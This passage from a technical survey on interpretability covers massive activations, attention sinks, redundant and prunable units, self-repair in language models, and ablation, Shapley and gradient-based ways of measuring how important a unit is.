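Owen and colleagues repeated the zero and mean replacements on a much wider range of models. They calculated separate means for first tokens and later tokens because the typical activation sizes differ greatly between the two. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
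| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing massive activations with their means was harmless in all of these models, which supports the claim that these activations are nearly constant. Setting them to zero had effects ranging from collapse to almost no change, so the claim that models can't do without them holds only for some models. The effect varied even within a model family, since zeroing badly damaged Gemma-2-2B but not Gemma-2-9B. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations.

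Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be harmed. Harm was more common in models whose largest activations rise sharply in the first layers, stay level, and fall sharply at the end, but Gemma-7B collapsed without fitting that pattern. An activation's size doesn't predict harm either, since an activation can be thousands of times larger than its neighbours and still be dispensable.

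### Separating massive activations from attention sinks

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) investigated whether attention sinks depend on massive activations. They are a different group from the one that named these activations. They trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models, changing one part of the design or training at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common it is for attention heads to concentrate on a sink.

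| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention or feed-forward block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Scaled tanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| No training on predictions at early positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

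The model with the scaled tanh had strong sinks but only small activations. Training only on predictions that had a long stretch of preceding text weakened the sinks, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Strong sinks and large activations therefore do not require each other. Perplexity barely changed in any of these runs.

The sinks almost disappeared when the model had the gate, which lets it turn each head up or down according to the current input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that an ordinary model uses the sink as an improvised gate, which lets a head ignore distant words when they don't help.

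An ablation by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the fully trained LLaMA3 8B model, they removed what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token, which prevented the massive activation from forming. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in the affected layers give that token a large share of their attention, but none did after the ablation.

The two results are compatible. LLaMA3 8B learned to make sinks out of massive activations, so removing the activations removes the sinks. A model that can't form massive activations during training learns to make sinks another way. Ablation can therefore show that a trained network relies on an activation, but testing whether that kind of network needs it requires retraining.

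### Where the constant comes from

Hidden units help produce massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) traced the first massive activations in Llama-3-8B to the outputs of the hidden units in a feed-forward layer.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out how this happens in LLaMA2-7B, whose hidden units are SwiGLU units with output u · SiLU(v). At the tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU(v) is close to v, so a unit's output is roughly u · v. In the units responsible, the weights for u and v point in almost the same direction, so the output grows with the square of the input's component along that direction. A few very large outgoing weights amplify the result further.

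The units that generate this constant have open gates, so they are not saturated. Their output is nearly fixed because their input is nearly fixed. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear transformation to it whatever text follows. In seven models, more than 98% of vocabulary tokens produced massive activations when placed first. Near the end of the network, other layers cancel these activations by adding values of the opposite sign.

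*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar jump at one layer of Qwen3-4B, where normalisation and the feed-forward layer together amplify the first token. After that layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction for every input, which the paper argues makes attention less adaptable. Masking some of the dominant coordinates before attention in a fine-tuned model raised its score on one science test from 86.69% to 87.54% without further training. The gain is small, but it suggests that even a constant activation the network needs may not be ideal.

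Chance largely determines which coordinate carries the constant. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random seeds. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the run they followed closely, the coordinate was fixed after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps.

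The size of a massive activation depends partly on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks each weight slightly at every step. In small models that McClendon and colleagues trained, the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so a fourfold increase in λ would roughly halve the peak. Size is therefore a poor measure of how much a model depends on a massive activation.

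### Constants that hold hidden units off

Another kind of constant, w·μ, acts directly on hidden units. It is the part of a unit's pre-activation that comes from its average input μ, and it shifts the pre-activation just as the bias b does. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured both terms in the feed-forward units of Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. In the middle layers, w·μ was typically about 50 times as large as b and usually negative. At layer 10, the median w·μ was −1.226 and the median b was −0.022. Most units are therefore off by default, mainly because of the constant part of their input.

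Tuomi then removed the part of the running total along the average direction at layer 10. The share of unit outputs above 0.5 rose from about 1% to about 10%, and the model's predictions changed substantially, with a KL divergence of 0.52. Removing the same amount along a random direction had almost no effect on the units and gave a KL divergence of 0.022. This control matches the size of the change, unlike the one in the original work on massive activations.

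Adding the removed amount back along a random direction did not turn the units off again, but adding it back along layer 18's average direction, which is very similar to layer 10's, restored nearly normal behaviour, with a divergence of 0.004. The units evidently respond to that particular direction, not just to the overall size of their input.

In Phi-2, this direction is mostly separate from the massive activations, though the two overlap in some other models. Tuomi ran most of the interventions only on Phi-2, but the removal test gave similar results in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two OPT models tested don't show the effect because a bias in their normalisation layers cancels the constant almost exactly.

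The average direction also varies with the kind of input, which a bias term would not. It was nearly the same across different samples of prose, somewhat different in computer code, and almost unrelated when the input was a single repeated token. On the repeated token, units at layer 24 were active at 79% of positions, compared with 9% on ordinary text.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations can also keep later units from switching on and off. Suppose a ReLU unit has a weight of 0.5 on a coordinate fixed at 10, and its other inputs together add between −2 and 2. Its pre-activation then stays between 3 and 7, so the unit is always on. Setting the coordinate to zero changes the range to −2 to 2, so small changes in the input can switch the unit on or off.

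To test the idea, they zeroed the four largest activations in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, and made tiny changes to the input chosen to alter the model's predictions. The share of predictions that survived these input changes fell from 59.38% to 1.95%. Zeroing four random activations lowered it only to 57.30%. Zeroing the largest four also cut ordinary accuracy from 63.48% to 25.98%, so the lost stability may partly reflect general damage. The random control again changes the activations by much less.

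Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations in image classifiers without attention, so attention sinks can't be the only possible use of these activations. The paper's mathematical argument assumes that one coordinate dominates the whole input, but in a language model this is true at only a few tokens.

### Does a constant contribute?

A massive activation looks essential when it is set to zero but unimportant when it is replaced with its mean, because zeroing removes its level, while using the mean removes only the variation around that level. LLaMA2-7B needs the level but hardly depends on the variation.

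One can reasonably say that such an activation contributes, because the model fails without it. The example network depends on unit 3 in the same way. At x = 0.5, the network outputs 0.92, which correctly indicates a positive input. If unit 3 were removed and not replaced, the network would output −1.08, which wrongly indicates a negative input. Unit 3 is therefore part of the explanation of how the network produces the right output.

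It is also reasonable to say that unit 3 contributes nothing, because a constant carries no information about the input and a parameter could supply it. The network's output rises by about 1.85 between x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. Units 1 and 2 account for practically all of this rise, while unit 3 changes it by only 0.0004, so unit 3 doesn't help explain why the two outputs differ.

The disagreement is partly about which comparison to use in an explanation. In the first case, the comparison is between the network and a version without the constant. In the second, it is between two inputs to the same network. A bias raises the same issue. Few people would say a bias carries information about the input, but nobody would delete one for that reason.

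Massive activations are harder to replace with a parameter than unit 3's constant is. An ordinary bias adds the same amount at every token, but a massive activation occurs at only a few, so replacing it with a bias would change the activations at all the other tokens. The extra keys and values are a closer substitute, but the billion-parameter model in Owen and colleagues' experiment still had massive activations with them.

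A constant can also affect how a network responds to differences between inputs. Unit 3's constant output cancels when two inputs are compared because it goes straight into a sum. If a constant c instead enters another unit, as in tanh(x + c), it determines how strongly that unit responds to x. The slope at x = 0 is 1 when c = 0 but only 0.00018 when c = 5. Similarly, the constant direction in Phi-2 carries almost no information about a particular sentence but helps determine which of its words can switch a unit on.

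## Redundant units and units that can be removed

A hidden unit may be removable because the network doesn't use its output, or because other units supply the same output. Writers often call both kinds redundant. An engineer can delete an unused unit and change nothing else. But when several units supply the same output, the engineer has to keep at least one of them and may have to adjust its outgoing weights.

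Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, separate the two cases with these definitions:

- Units are *prunable* if deleting them, with no other change, leaves the network computing nearly the same function over a stated distribution of inputs.
- A unit is *redundant* if its output over those inputs is a linear combination of the outputs of other units in its layer.

Suppose unit k is redundant, so that hₖ = c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … on every input. Deleting k then does no harm if every weight from another unit i to a unit j in the next layer changes to

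new wⱼᵢ = wⱼᵢ + wⱼₖ·cᵢ

Sussmann's conditions for merging tanh units cover the special case in which hₖ equals one other unit's output or its negative.

Redundancy is a property of a group of units more than of any single unit. Units 1 and 2 of the example network are copies, so one of them is redundant, but nothing determines which. Casper and colleagues therefore count redundant units without identifying them. They write the layer's outputs as a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The rank of the matrix is the number of linearly independent units, and subtracting it from the total number of units gives the number of redundant ones.

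By these definitions, unit 4 of the example network is prunable, and one of units 1 and 2 is redundant. Unit 3 is neither, because deleting it without correcting the bias halves the accuracy, and no combination of tanh(x) and tanh(3x) comes close to its constant output.

### Three ways to double a network

Casper and colleagues show that a network can have either property without the other. They start from a narrow network whose last hidden layer has outputs u and whose output weights are θ, so the network computes θ·u, the sum of each unit's output times its weight. They then double the number of units in that layer in three ways that leave the network's output unchanged.

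| Outputs of the doubled layer | Output weights | Extra prunable units? | Extra redundant units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and a copy of u | θ and 0 | yes | yes |
| u and unrelated outputs v | θ and 0 | yes | no |
| u and a copy of u | ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b) | no, if b is large | yes |

In the second row, the outputs v are uncorrelated with u and with each other, so no unit can replace another, but the v units are useless because their weights are zero. Unit 4 is roughly of this kind, though its output resembles those of units 1 and 2.

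The third row relies on large weights that cancel. In the example network, units 1 and 2 each have an outgoing weight of 1, for a sum of 2. Changing the weights to 101 and −99 keeps the sum at 2 and leaves the function unchanged. But deleting unit 1 then leaves −99·tanh(x), which has the wrong sign for nearly every input. Deleting unit 2 instead leaves 101·tanh(x), which has the right sign but is about 50 times too large. Deleting either unit and setting the other's outgoing weight to 2 preserves the function.

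Cancellation can also hide units that can be removed only as a pair. If the network had two more copies of tanh(x), with weights of 100 and −100, they would cancel out, so deleting both would be harmless. Deleting only the copy with weight 100 would reverse the network's predictions.

### What happens as networks get wider

Wider networks usually perform at least as well as narrow ones, even when they have far more weights than training examples. Casper and colleagues investigated whether this is because the extra units are mostly prunable or redundant. They trained several kinds of network at widths from a quarter of the standard size to four times that size. The largest were the image classifiers ResNet18 and Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Because of hardware limits, they widened only one layer in the widest Inception-v3 tests. The smallest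 networks had a single hidden layer and learned from random inputs.

Finding the largest set of units that can be removed is NP-hard, so they ablated units at random and estimated how many they could remove while 80% of the test labels stayed the same. To count redundant units, they used principal component analysis to find the smallest number of combined signals that accounts for 95% of a layer's variance.

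They report their main result as the *gain*, the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units grows when the width doubles. They show that the expected gain is 2 for untrained networks with random weights, so the share of such units stays the same as the width grows. After training, the gain was above 2 in all but two cases: redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in one type of network trained on random labels.

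The number of useful units can still grow when the gain is above 2. If a layer of 100 units has 20 prunable ones and the gain is 3, a layer of 200 has 60. The prunable share rises from 20% to 30%, but the number of other units also rises, from 80 to 140. Casper and colleagues also found that the number of units that were neither prunable nor redundant grew, but less than doubled.

The type of spare unit depended on the architecture and the starting weights. In ResNet18 and Inception-v3, the number of prunable units grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant units grew at about the same rate. In AlexNet, a smaller image classifier, the result depended on the variance of the random starting weights. With one setting, wider networks tolerated random ablation much better than narrow ones. With another, they gained little tolerance, but their units became much more correlated.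 Learning rate and batch size had no visible effect on these trends, and standard methods for reducing overfitting had modest effects.

Spare units don't show that a network has learned anything general. Casper and colleagues trained some networks on randomly labelled images, which a network can only memorise. At the standard size and above, these networks fitted at least 99% of their training labels, and they too developed more spare units when made wider.

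The lack of spare units is equally weak evidence that a task needs a large network. Suppose the task is to compute the parity of N binary inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and an extra input always equals that parity. One hidden unit can read the answer from the extra input. A network that ignores that input can compute the parity with 2^N hidden units, each detecting one pattern of the other inputs, and all of them are necessary. With N = 10, a network with 1,024 necessary units gives the same answers as a network with one.

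The two counts are also hard to compare. In image classifiers, Casper and colleagues treated each position in the image as a separate unit when testing for prunable units, but not when counting redundant ones. Principal component analysis subtracts each unit's mean, so it ignores any constant level in its output. In the example network, a single component accounts for 99% of the variance, because unit 3 hardly varies and unit 4's output has a correlation of 0.98 with the outputs of units 1 and 2. The method would therefore count three of the four units as redundant.

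That count is defensible if someone adjusts the remaining weights. Unit 4 contributes nothing to the original network, but a network that kept it and removed the other three would still produce an output with the right sign for almost every input, provided unit 4 had an outgoing weight of 1.17 and the output bias included unit 3's mean.

The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) reports an estimate by Dalvi and colleagues that 85% of the neurons in pre-trained language models were redundant. Dalvi and colleagues grouped neurons whose activities were highly correlated, so the figure doesn't mean that one could delete 85% of the neurons and leave the rest unchanged. The survey also uses "neuron" for any single number in a component's output, which includes more than hidden units.

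### Why removing one unit at a time misleads

With either unit 1 or unit 2 removed, the example network mislabels only about one input in 11,000. With both removed, it labels every input negative and its accuracy falls to 50%. Testing each unit separately and then deleting all those that seemed unnecessary would therefore break the network.

The output error also shows the interaction. Removing either unit alone gives an average squared error of 0.238, so if the effects were additive, removing both would give 0.477. It actually gives 0.954, because doubling the missing amount quadruples its square.

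Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe the opposite case. Two binary units are each on for half of the inputs, independently of each other, and the correct label is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Either unit's output alone gives no information about the label, but the two outputs together determine it. Researchers call this *synergy*, information that several units carry jointly but not separately.

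Recordings of single units miss synergy, but ablation detects it. If the first unit is fixed at 0, the network outputs the second unit's value, which is right half the time. The table compares this pair with the two copies in the example network.

| Units removed | Accuracy with two copies | Accuracy with a synergistic pair |
|---|---|---|
| neither | about 100% | 100% |
| the first | about 100% | 50% |
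| the second | about 100% | 50% |
| both | 50% | 50% |

Adding up the losses from ablating each unit alone gives almost zero for the copies and 100 percentage points for the synergistic pair. Removing both units together actually causes a loss of 50 points in each case.

Amjad and colleagues found signs of both patterns in image classifiers. They ranked the units in a layer by how much information each carried about the correct label, then ablated them cumulatively from the top or the bottom of the ranking. In the 500-unit fourth hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, they had to ablate about 250 of the top-ranked units to destroy the network's ability to classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance, so more than half of the group was redundant.

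They suspected synergy in the first layer of the same network. Its units varied a lot, but each carried little information about the label, and ablating them in ranked order had about the same effect as ablating them at random. They did not measure joint information directly, so the synergy is an inference.

Cumulative ablation needs only about as many tests as there are units, but it tests only one sequence of groups, so a poor ranking can make it miss an important group. A safer procedure is to delete one unit, test all the others again, and repeat. After unit 1 was deleted, the new tests would show that unit 2 had become essential. For a layer of 1,000 units, this procedure could take about 500,000 tests, and it would still miss pairs that can be removed only together, such as the two copies with weights of 100 and −100.

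Sajjad and colleagues note that finding groups by testing every combination is NP-hard. One approximation they describe groups units with correlated activity before ablating them. This would put units 1 and 2 together but separate the synergistic pair, whose outputs are uncorrelated.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Units 1 and 2 are in the same layer, so removing one doesn't change what the other outputs. In a deeper network, removing a unit can change the outputs of later components in ways that partly compensate for its loss.

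An early example came from GPT-2 small performing indirect object identification, the task of completing a prompt about Mary and John with the right name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model gets about 80% of such prompts right. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained its behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these, other heads in later layers, which they called backup name movers, began to copy the name instead.

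*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) later showed that "backup" is a misleading name. On ordinary text, the same heads sometimes copy names without any ablation, and they also start copying names when given the input that the name movers normally receive. They therefore seem to be ordinary heads that respond to the same signal, which an earlier head usually uses up.

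McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when one whole attention layer is ablated, another can compensate. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, and measured each layer's direct and total effects. The *direct effect* is what a layer's output adds directly to the score of the predicted token. The *total effect* is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and everything after it is recomputed.

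McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes the direct effect and can also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and the direct effect of layer 20 rose to partly compensate, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The model was trained without dropout, which might otherwise have explained this tolerance.

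Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = (change in the right token's score) − (change in the ablated head's direct effect)

If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Measurements on a million tokens of text for several of the models showed self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the original effect, so the score rose when the head was ablated.

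### How later components compensate

Part of self-repair comes from the model's rescaling of its running total, which divides the total by a number, the scale, that grows with the total's size. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the network makes the total smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it, Rushing and Nanda show that with no other compensation

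change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · (original score) + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct token's original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, without any other component compensating for the head.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head closely. On the tokens where it mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. In many layers, rescaling restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because the values varied so much that they capped each one between 0 and 100%.

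Hidden units provide another mechanism, which Rushing and Nanda call *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's score, and hidden units in a later layer respond to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both the 1 and the subtraction it triggers, so the score falls by only 0.3.

A few hidden units often do much of this repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 hidden units per layer, the unit that contributed most to the repair restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. The units responsible varied with the text. For one head in a smaller model, no hidden unit was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

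More recent work by Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, suggests that this kind of cancellation is part of normal operation. They compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total when nothing has been ablated. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, so the second would cancel about a fifth of the first if the two were equally large.

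The pattern develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and visible by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. Weakening or removing a layer should therefore also weaken the correction that follows, and someone who looked only at the ablation would count that weaker correction as repair. This can't fully explain repair, because GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern but does have backup heads.

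Rushing and Nanda concluded that much of self-repair may be a side effect of other mechanisms, though they had at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. They also discuss a broader explanation, the *iterative inference hypothesis*, on which each layer takes its input as a draft prediction and refines it to reduce the remaining error. A later layer would then reduce the error left by an ablated layer. The evidence is mixed. Some heads reduce their output when they receive a copy of it as input, which fits the hypothesis. But heads that perform certain basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

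Self-repair makes it unclear how important an ablated component is. Suppose a head has a large direct effect on the output, but later components fully compensate when it is ablated. An explanation of the network's normal behaviour should include the head, because it contributes to the output of the intact network, but someone shrinking the network could remove it. Measuring the direct effect gives the information needed for the explanation. It misses everything the head contributes through later components, though, so it can't entirely replace ablation.

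Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even when self-repair shrinks their measured effects. Components of borderline importance are easier to misclassify.

### Removing a direction shared by many units

When many units carry the same signal, an alternative to finding them all is to remove the signal itself. Write y for the list of numbers a layer outputs, and d for a direction in that space, scaled to length 1. Removing the direction means replacing y with

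y − (y·d)·d

The number y·d measures how much of the signal is present, and subtracting that amount along d leaves none, whichever units produced it.

The same operation works on the outputs of hidden units. Units 1 and 2 both output tanh(x), so their shared direction is (1, 1)/√2. Removing this direction sets both outputs to 0, and accuracy falls to 50%. Removing the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, has no effect because the two outputs never differ.

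*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compared the two kinds of ablation in a language model with 125 million parameters. A quarter of each feed-forward layer's budget went to hidden units that combine two values between 0 and 1. Each pair of values, A and B, produces A·B, which is high when both are high, and A·(1 − B), which is high when A is high and B is low. This makes some units easy to interpret, such as one in the first layer that separates common function words and punctuation from content words.

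Ablating that unit changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats, or about a 0.1% change in the probability given to the right token. But removing the direction that distinguishes function words from content words raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. The corresponding ratio for a unit that responds to sentence boundaries was 228. Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so ablating single units badly understates the feature's importance.

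The ratios are weaker evidence than they look. A layer's output may vary much more along a meaningful direction than along a random one, so the random control may remove far less activity. A large ratio can also reflect little absolute damage if removing the random direction did almost none. The experiment used one small model with an unusual design.

Removing all the special units from one layer at a time raised the loss by amounts that add up to about 3.5 nats. Removing them from every layer at once raised it by 5.16 nats, so the layers partly compensated for one another. Removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, which means that most of the damage was not specific to the special units.

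The main difficulty with ablating directions is knowing which direction to remove. Oskin could derive it from units with a readable function, but most networks have few such units. A direction estimated from activity alone may also include units that the network doesn't use, such as unit 4, whose output is highly correlated with those of units 1 and 2. Subtracting all of (y·d)·d also removes any constant level along d as well as the variation, so the damage may come from the missing constant.

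### Shapley values

A third remedy is to measure a unit's effect in many different groups and average the results. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, does this in a standard way. Let v(S) be the network's accuracy when only the units in the set S work normally and the others are ablated. The value of unit i in a layer of n units is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

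where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of units in S. Equivalently, start with all units ablated and restore them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when unit i comes back.

For units 1 and 2, with unit 3 left in place, accuracy is 50% with neither unit and about 100% with one or both. Half the time unit 1 comes back first and raises accuracy by 50 points, and half the time it comes back second and adds nothing:

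φ₁ = ½ · (100 − 50) + ½ · (100 − 100) = 25

Unit 2 also gets 25, so together they account for the full 50 points. Single ablation would have given each unit almost no credit.

In the synergistic pair, accuracy is 50% unless both units work. Restoring the first unit adds nothing and restoring the second adds 50 points, so each unit again has a value of 25 when averaged over both orders. An engineer therefore cannot tell from this score alone whether one unit of a pair can be removed or both are needed.

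Shapley values also depend on the value that replaces an ablated unit's output. If all four units of the example network are included and ablation sets outputs to 0, unit 3 gets 33.3 points, units 1 and 2 get 8.3 each, and unit 4 gets 0. If ablation sets each output to its mean instead, unit 3 gets 0 and units 1 and 2 get 25 each.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of units, which is 16 subsets for four units and more than a million for 20. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) therefore estimates the values by sampling. Its algorithm focuses on finding the units with the highest values, and the paper reports that it finds them orders of magnitude faster than earlier approximations.

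They applied it to the filters of Inception-v3, which are hidden units that the network applies at every position in an image. Removing just the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed the network's accuracy on ImageNet. They also used the method to find filters responsible for biased predictions in facial recognition and for vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs, and could quickly repair models by removing those filters. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) uses Shapley values for software testing, dividing the change in the model's loss among the neurons.

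These uses rely on high Shapley values. Low values are a less reliable guide to which units can be removed, because redundant units split the credit for what they do. If 100 identical units did the job of units 1 and 2, and any one of them were enough, each would have a Shapley value of only half a percentage point. A rule that deleted every unit scoring below one point would delete all 100 and reduce the network's accuracy to chance.

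## Combining activation statistics, weights, gradients and ablation

A unit's variance shows how much its output changes, but not whether later layers use the changes. The obvious next step is to look at the unit's outgoing weights. However, Mozer and Smolensky gave four reasons why a unit with large outgoing weights may still have little effect:

- The effects of its connections may cancel each other.
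- The units it feeds may be near saturation, so that even a large input hardly moves them.
- The units it feeds may themselves have small outgoing weights.
- Its own activity may be nearly constant, in which case a bias could replace it.

Suppose a unit adds between −0.5 and 0.5 to the pre-activation of a tanh unit that otherwise stays at 5. The tanh unit's output stays between 0.99975 and 0.99997. The first unit's variance and outgoing weight may both be large, but we can't tell from either that it barely affects the tanh unit's output.

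### The relevance of a unit

Mozer and Smolensky's answer was to measure the effect of removal directly. They defined the relevance of unit i as

ρᵢ = (error without unit i) − (error with unit i)

where the error is the network's total error on its training set. This is zero ablation, with the change in error as the metric. With n units and p training examples, it takes about n × p extra runs of the network, which was a serious cost in 1988 and still is for large models.

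To estimate ρᵢ more cheaply, Mozer and Smolensky imagined a dial αᵢ on each unit that multiplies its output. At αᵢ = 1 the unit works normally, and at αᵢ = 0 it is gone, so

ρᵢ = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1)

The derivative of E at αᵢ = 1 is the slope of the error when someone turns the dial down very slightly. If the error keeps that slope all the way down to 0, then

ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1

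Backpropagation can compute this derivative for every unit in one backward pass per example. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the unit's output times the gradient of the error with respect to that output. The estimate therefore combines the unit's activity, the weights and the effects of later layers, but it assumes that the effect of a small change predicts the effect of a large one.

The estimate also depends on the choice of error. The derivative of a squared error shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target, so in a well-trained network the estimate can be close to zero even for a crucial unit. In the example network, if the targets are the network's own normal outputs, the squared-error estimate is 0 for all four units, although deleting unit 3 causes an average squared error of 4.0. In Mozer and Smolensky's network with one unit for a rule and one for its exception,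 the exception unit even ranked slightly higher than the rule unit under squared error. They used the absolute error instead. In the example network, as the dial turns down from 1, the absolute error rises at an average rate of 0.43 for units 1 and 2, 2.0 for unit 3 and 0 for unit 4. These estimates are exact because each unit's output goes straight into a sum.

One of their tests had four inputs, A to D, of which A alone determined the answer. From A to D, the inputs' correlations with the answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0, and their weights after training were 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any other input hardly changed it, even though the weights suggested that B and C were useful. The derivative estimates were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02, which single out A but understate its relevance by a factor of almost 12. Saturation probably caused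 the underestimate, since training had pushed the outputs close to their targets of −1 and 1, where the response curve is nearly flat.

A correct relevance ranking is often enough to choose what to remove. In another test, the network had to sort trains into two groups using seven features, although it needed only two. Repeatedly removing the least relevant input and retraining left a sufficient pair of features in all 100 runs. Removing inputs at random would have left a sufficient pair 9.5% of the time.

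### Two gradients for the same unit

For a saturated unit, a gradient score depends heavily on where one takes the gradient. Unit 3 of the example network has the pre-activation z = 5 − x and the output h = tanh(z), and it contributes 2h to f. The gradient at its output is

∂f/∂h = 2

The gradient at its pre-activation also includes the slope of tanh:

∂f/∂z = 2 · (1 − h²)

At x = 0 this is only about 0.0004. Unit 3 is the most influential unit in the network when judged at its output, but it has very little influence when judged at its pre-activation.

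Both gradients are correct. A small change to the unit's output would directly change f, while a small change to its inputs would have almost no effect on f. Removing the unit is a large change, which neither gradient describes. Setting z to 0 at x = 0 also sets h to 0 and lowers f by 2.0. Multiplying the pre-activation gradient by the change in z, which is −5, predicts a fall of 0.0018, less than a thousandth of the true value. Multiplying the output gradient by the change in h predicts the fall correctly.

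The distinction affects a recent measure called GraMa. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, kept the form of the dormant score but replaced the size of a unit's output with the size of its gradient:

Gᵢ = (mean size of the gradient for unit i) / (layer's average of the same quantity)

A unit counts as inactive if Gᵢ is at or below a threshold, which was 0.01 in several of the paper's experiments. The formula takes the gradient at the unit's output, but the proof that every dead ReLU unit scores 0 relies on the slope of ReLU, so it applies to the gradient at the pre-activation. A dead ReLU unit with an outgoing weight of 2 can have a gradient of 2 at its output, because the next layer would respond if the unit became active.

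For the example network, using the gradient of f, the scores are 1, 1, 2 and 0 at the outputs and about 2, 2, 0.002 and 0 at the pre-activations. Unit 3 is therefore the most active unit when scored at the outputs, but inactive when scored at the pre-activations. Classifying it as inactive is reasonable for GraMa's purpose of finding units that have stopped learning, but a low score does not make it safe to set unit 3 to zero.

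### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline value and the actual one. A gradient taken at only one point can violate a requirement that the method's inventors called sensitivity. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* restates this requirement, under which a feature must get a non-zero score if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output changes.

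Researchers first applied the method to a network's inputs, but it also works for a pre-activation:

score = (z − z₀) · (average of ∂f/∂z on the straight path from z₀ to z)

For unit 3 at x = 0, with a baseline of z₀ = 0, the path runs from 0 to 5. It crosses the steep part of tanh, and the average gradient is 0.4. The score is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, which equals the change in f.

In practice, a computer averages the gradient at a limited number of points, and saturated units need many points. Ten evenly spaced points from z = 0.5 to z = 5 give a score of 1.50, which is a quarter too low because the steepest part of the curve lies before the first point. A hundred points give 1.95.

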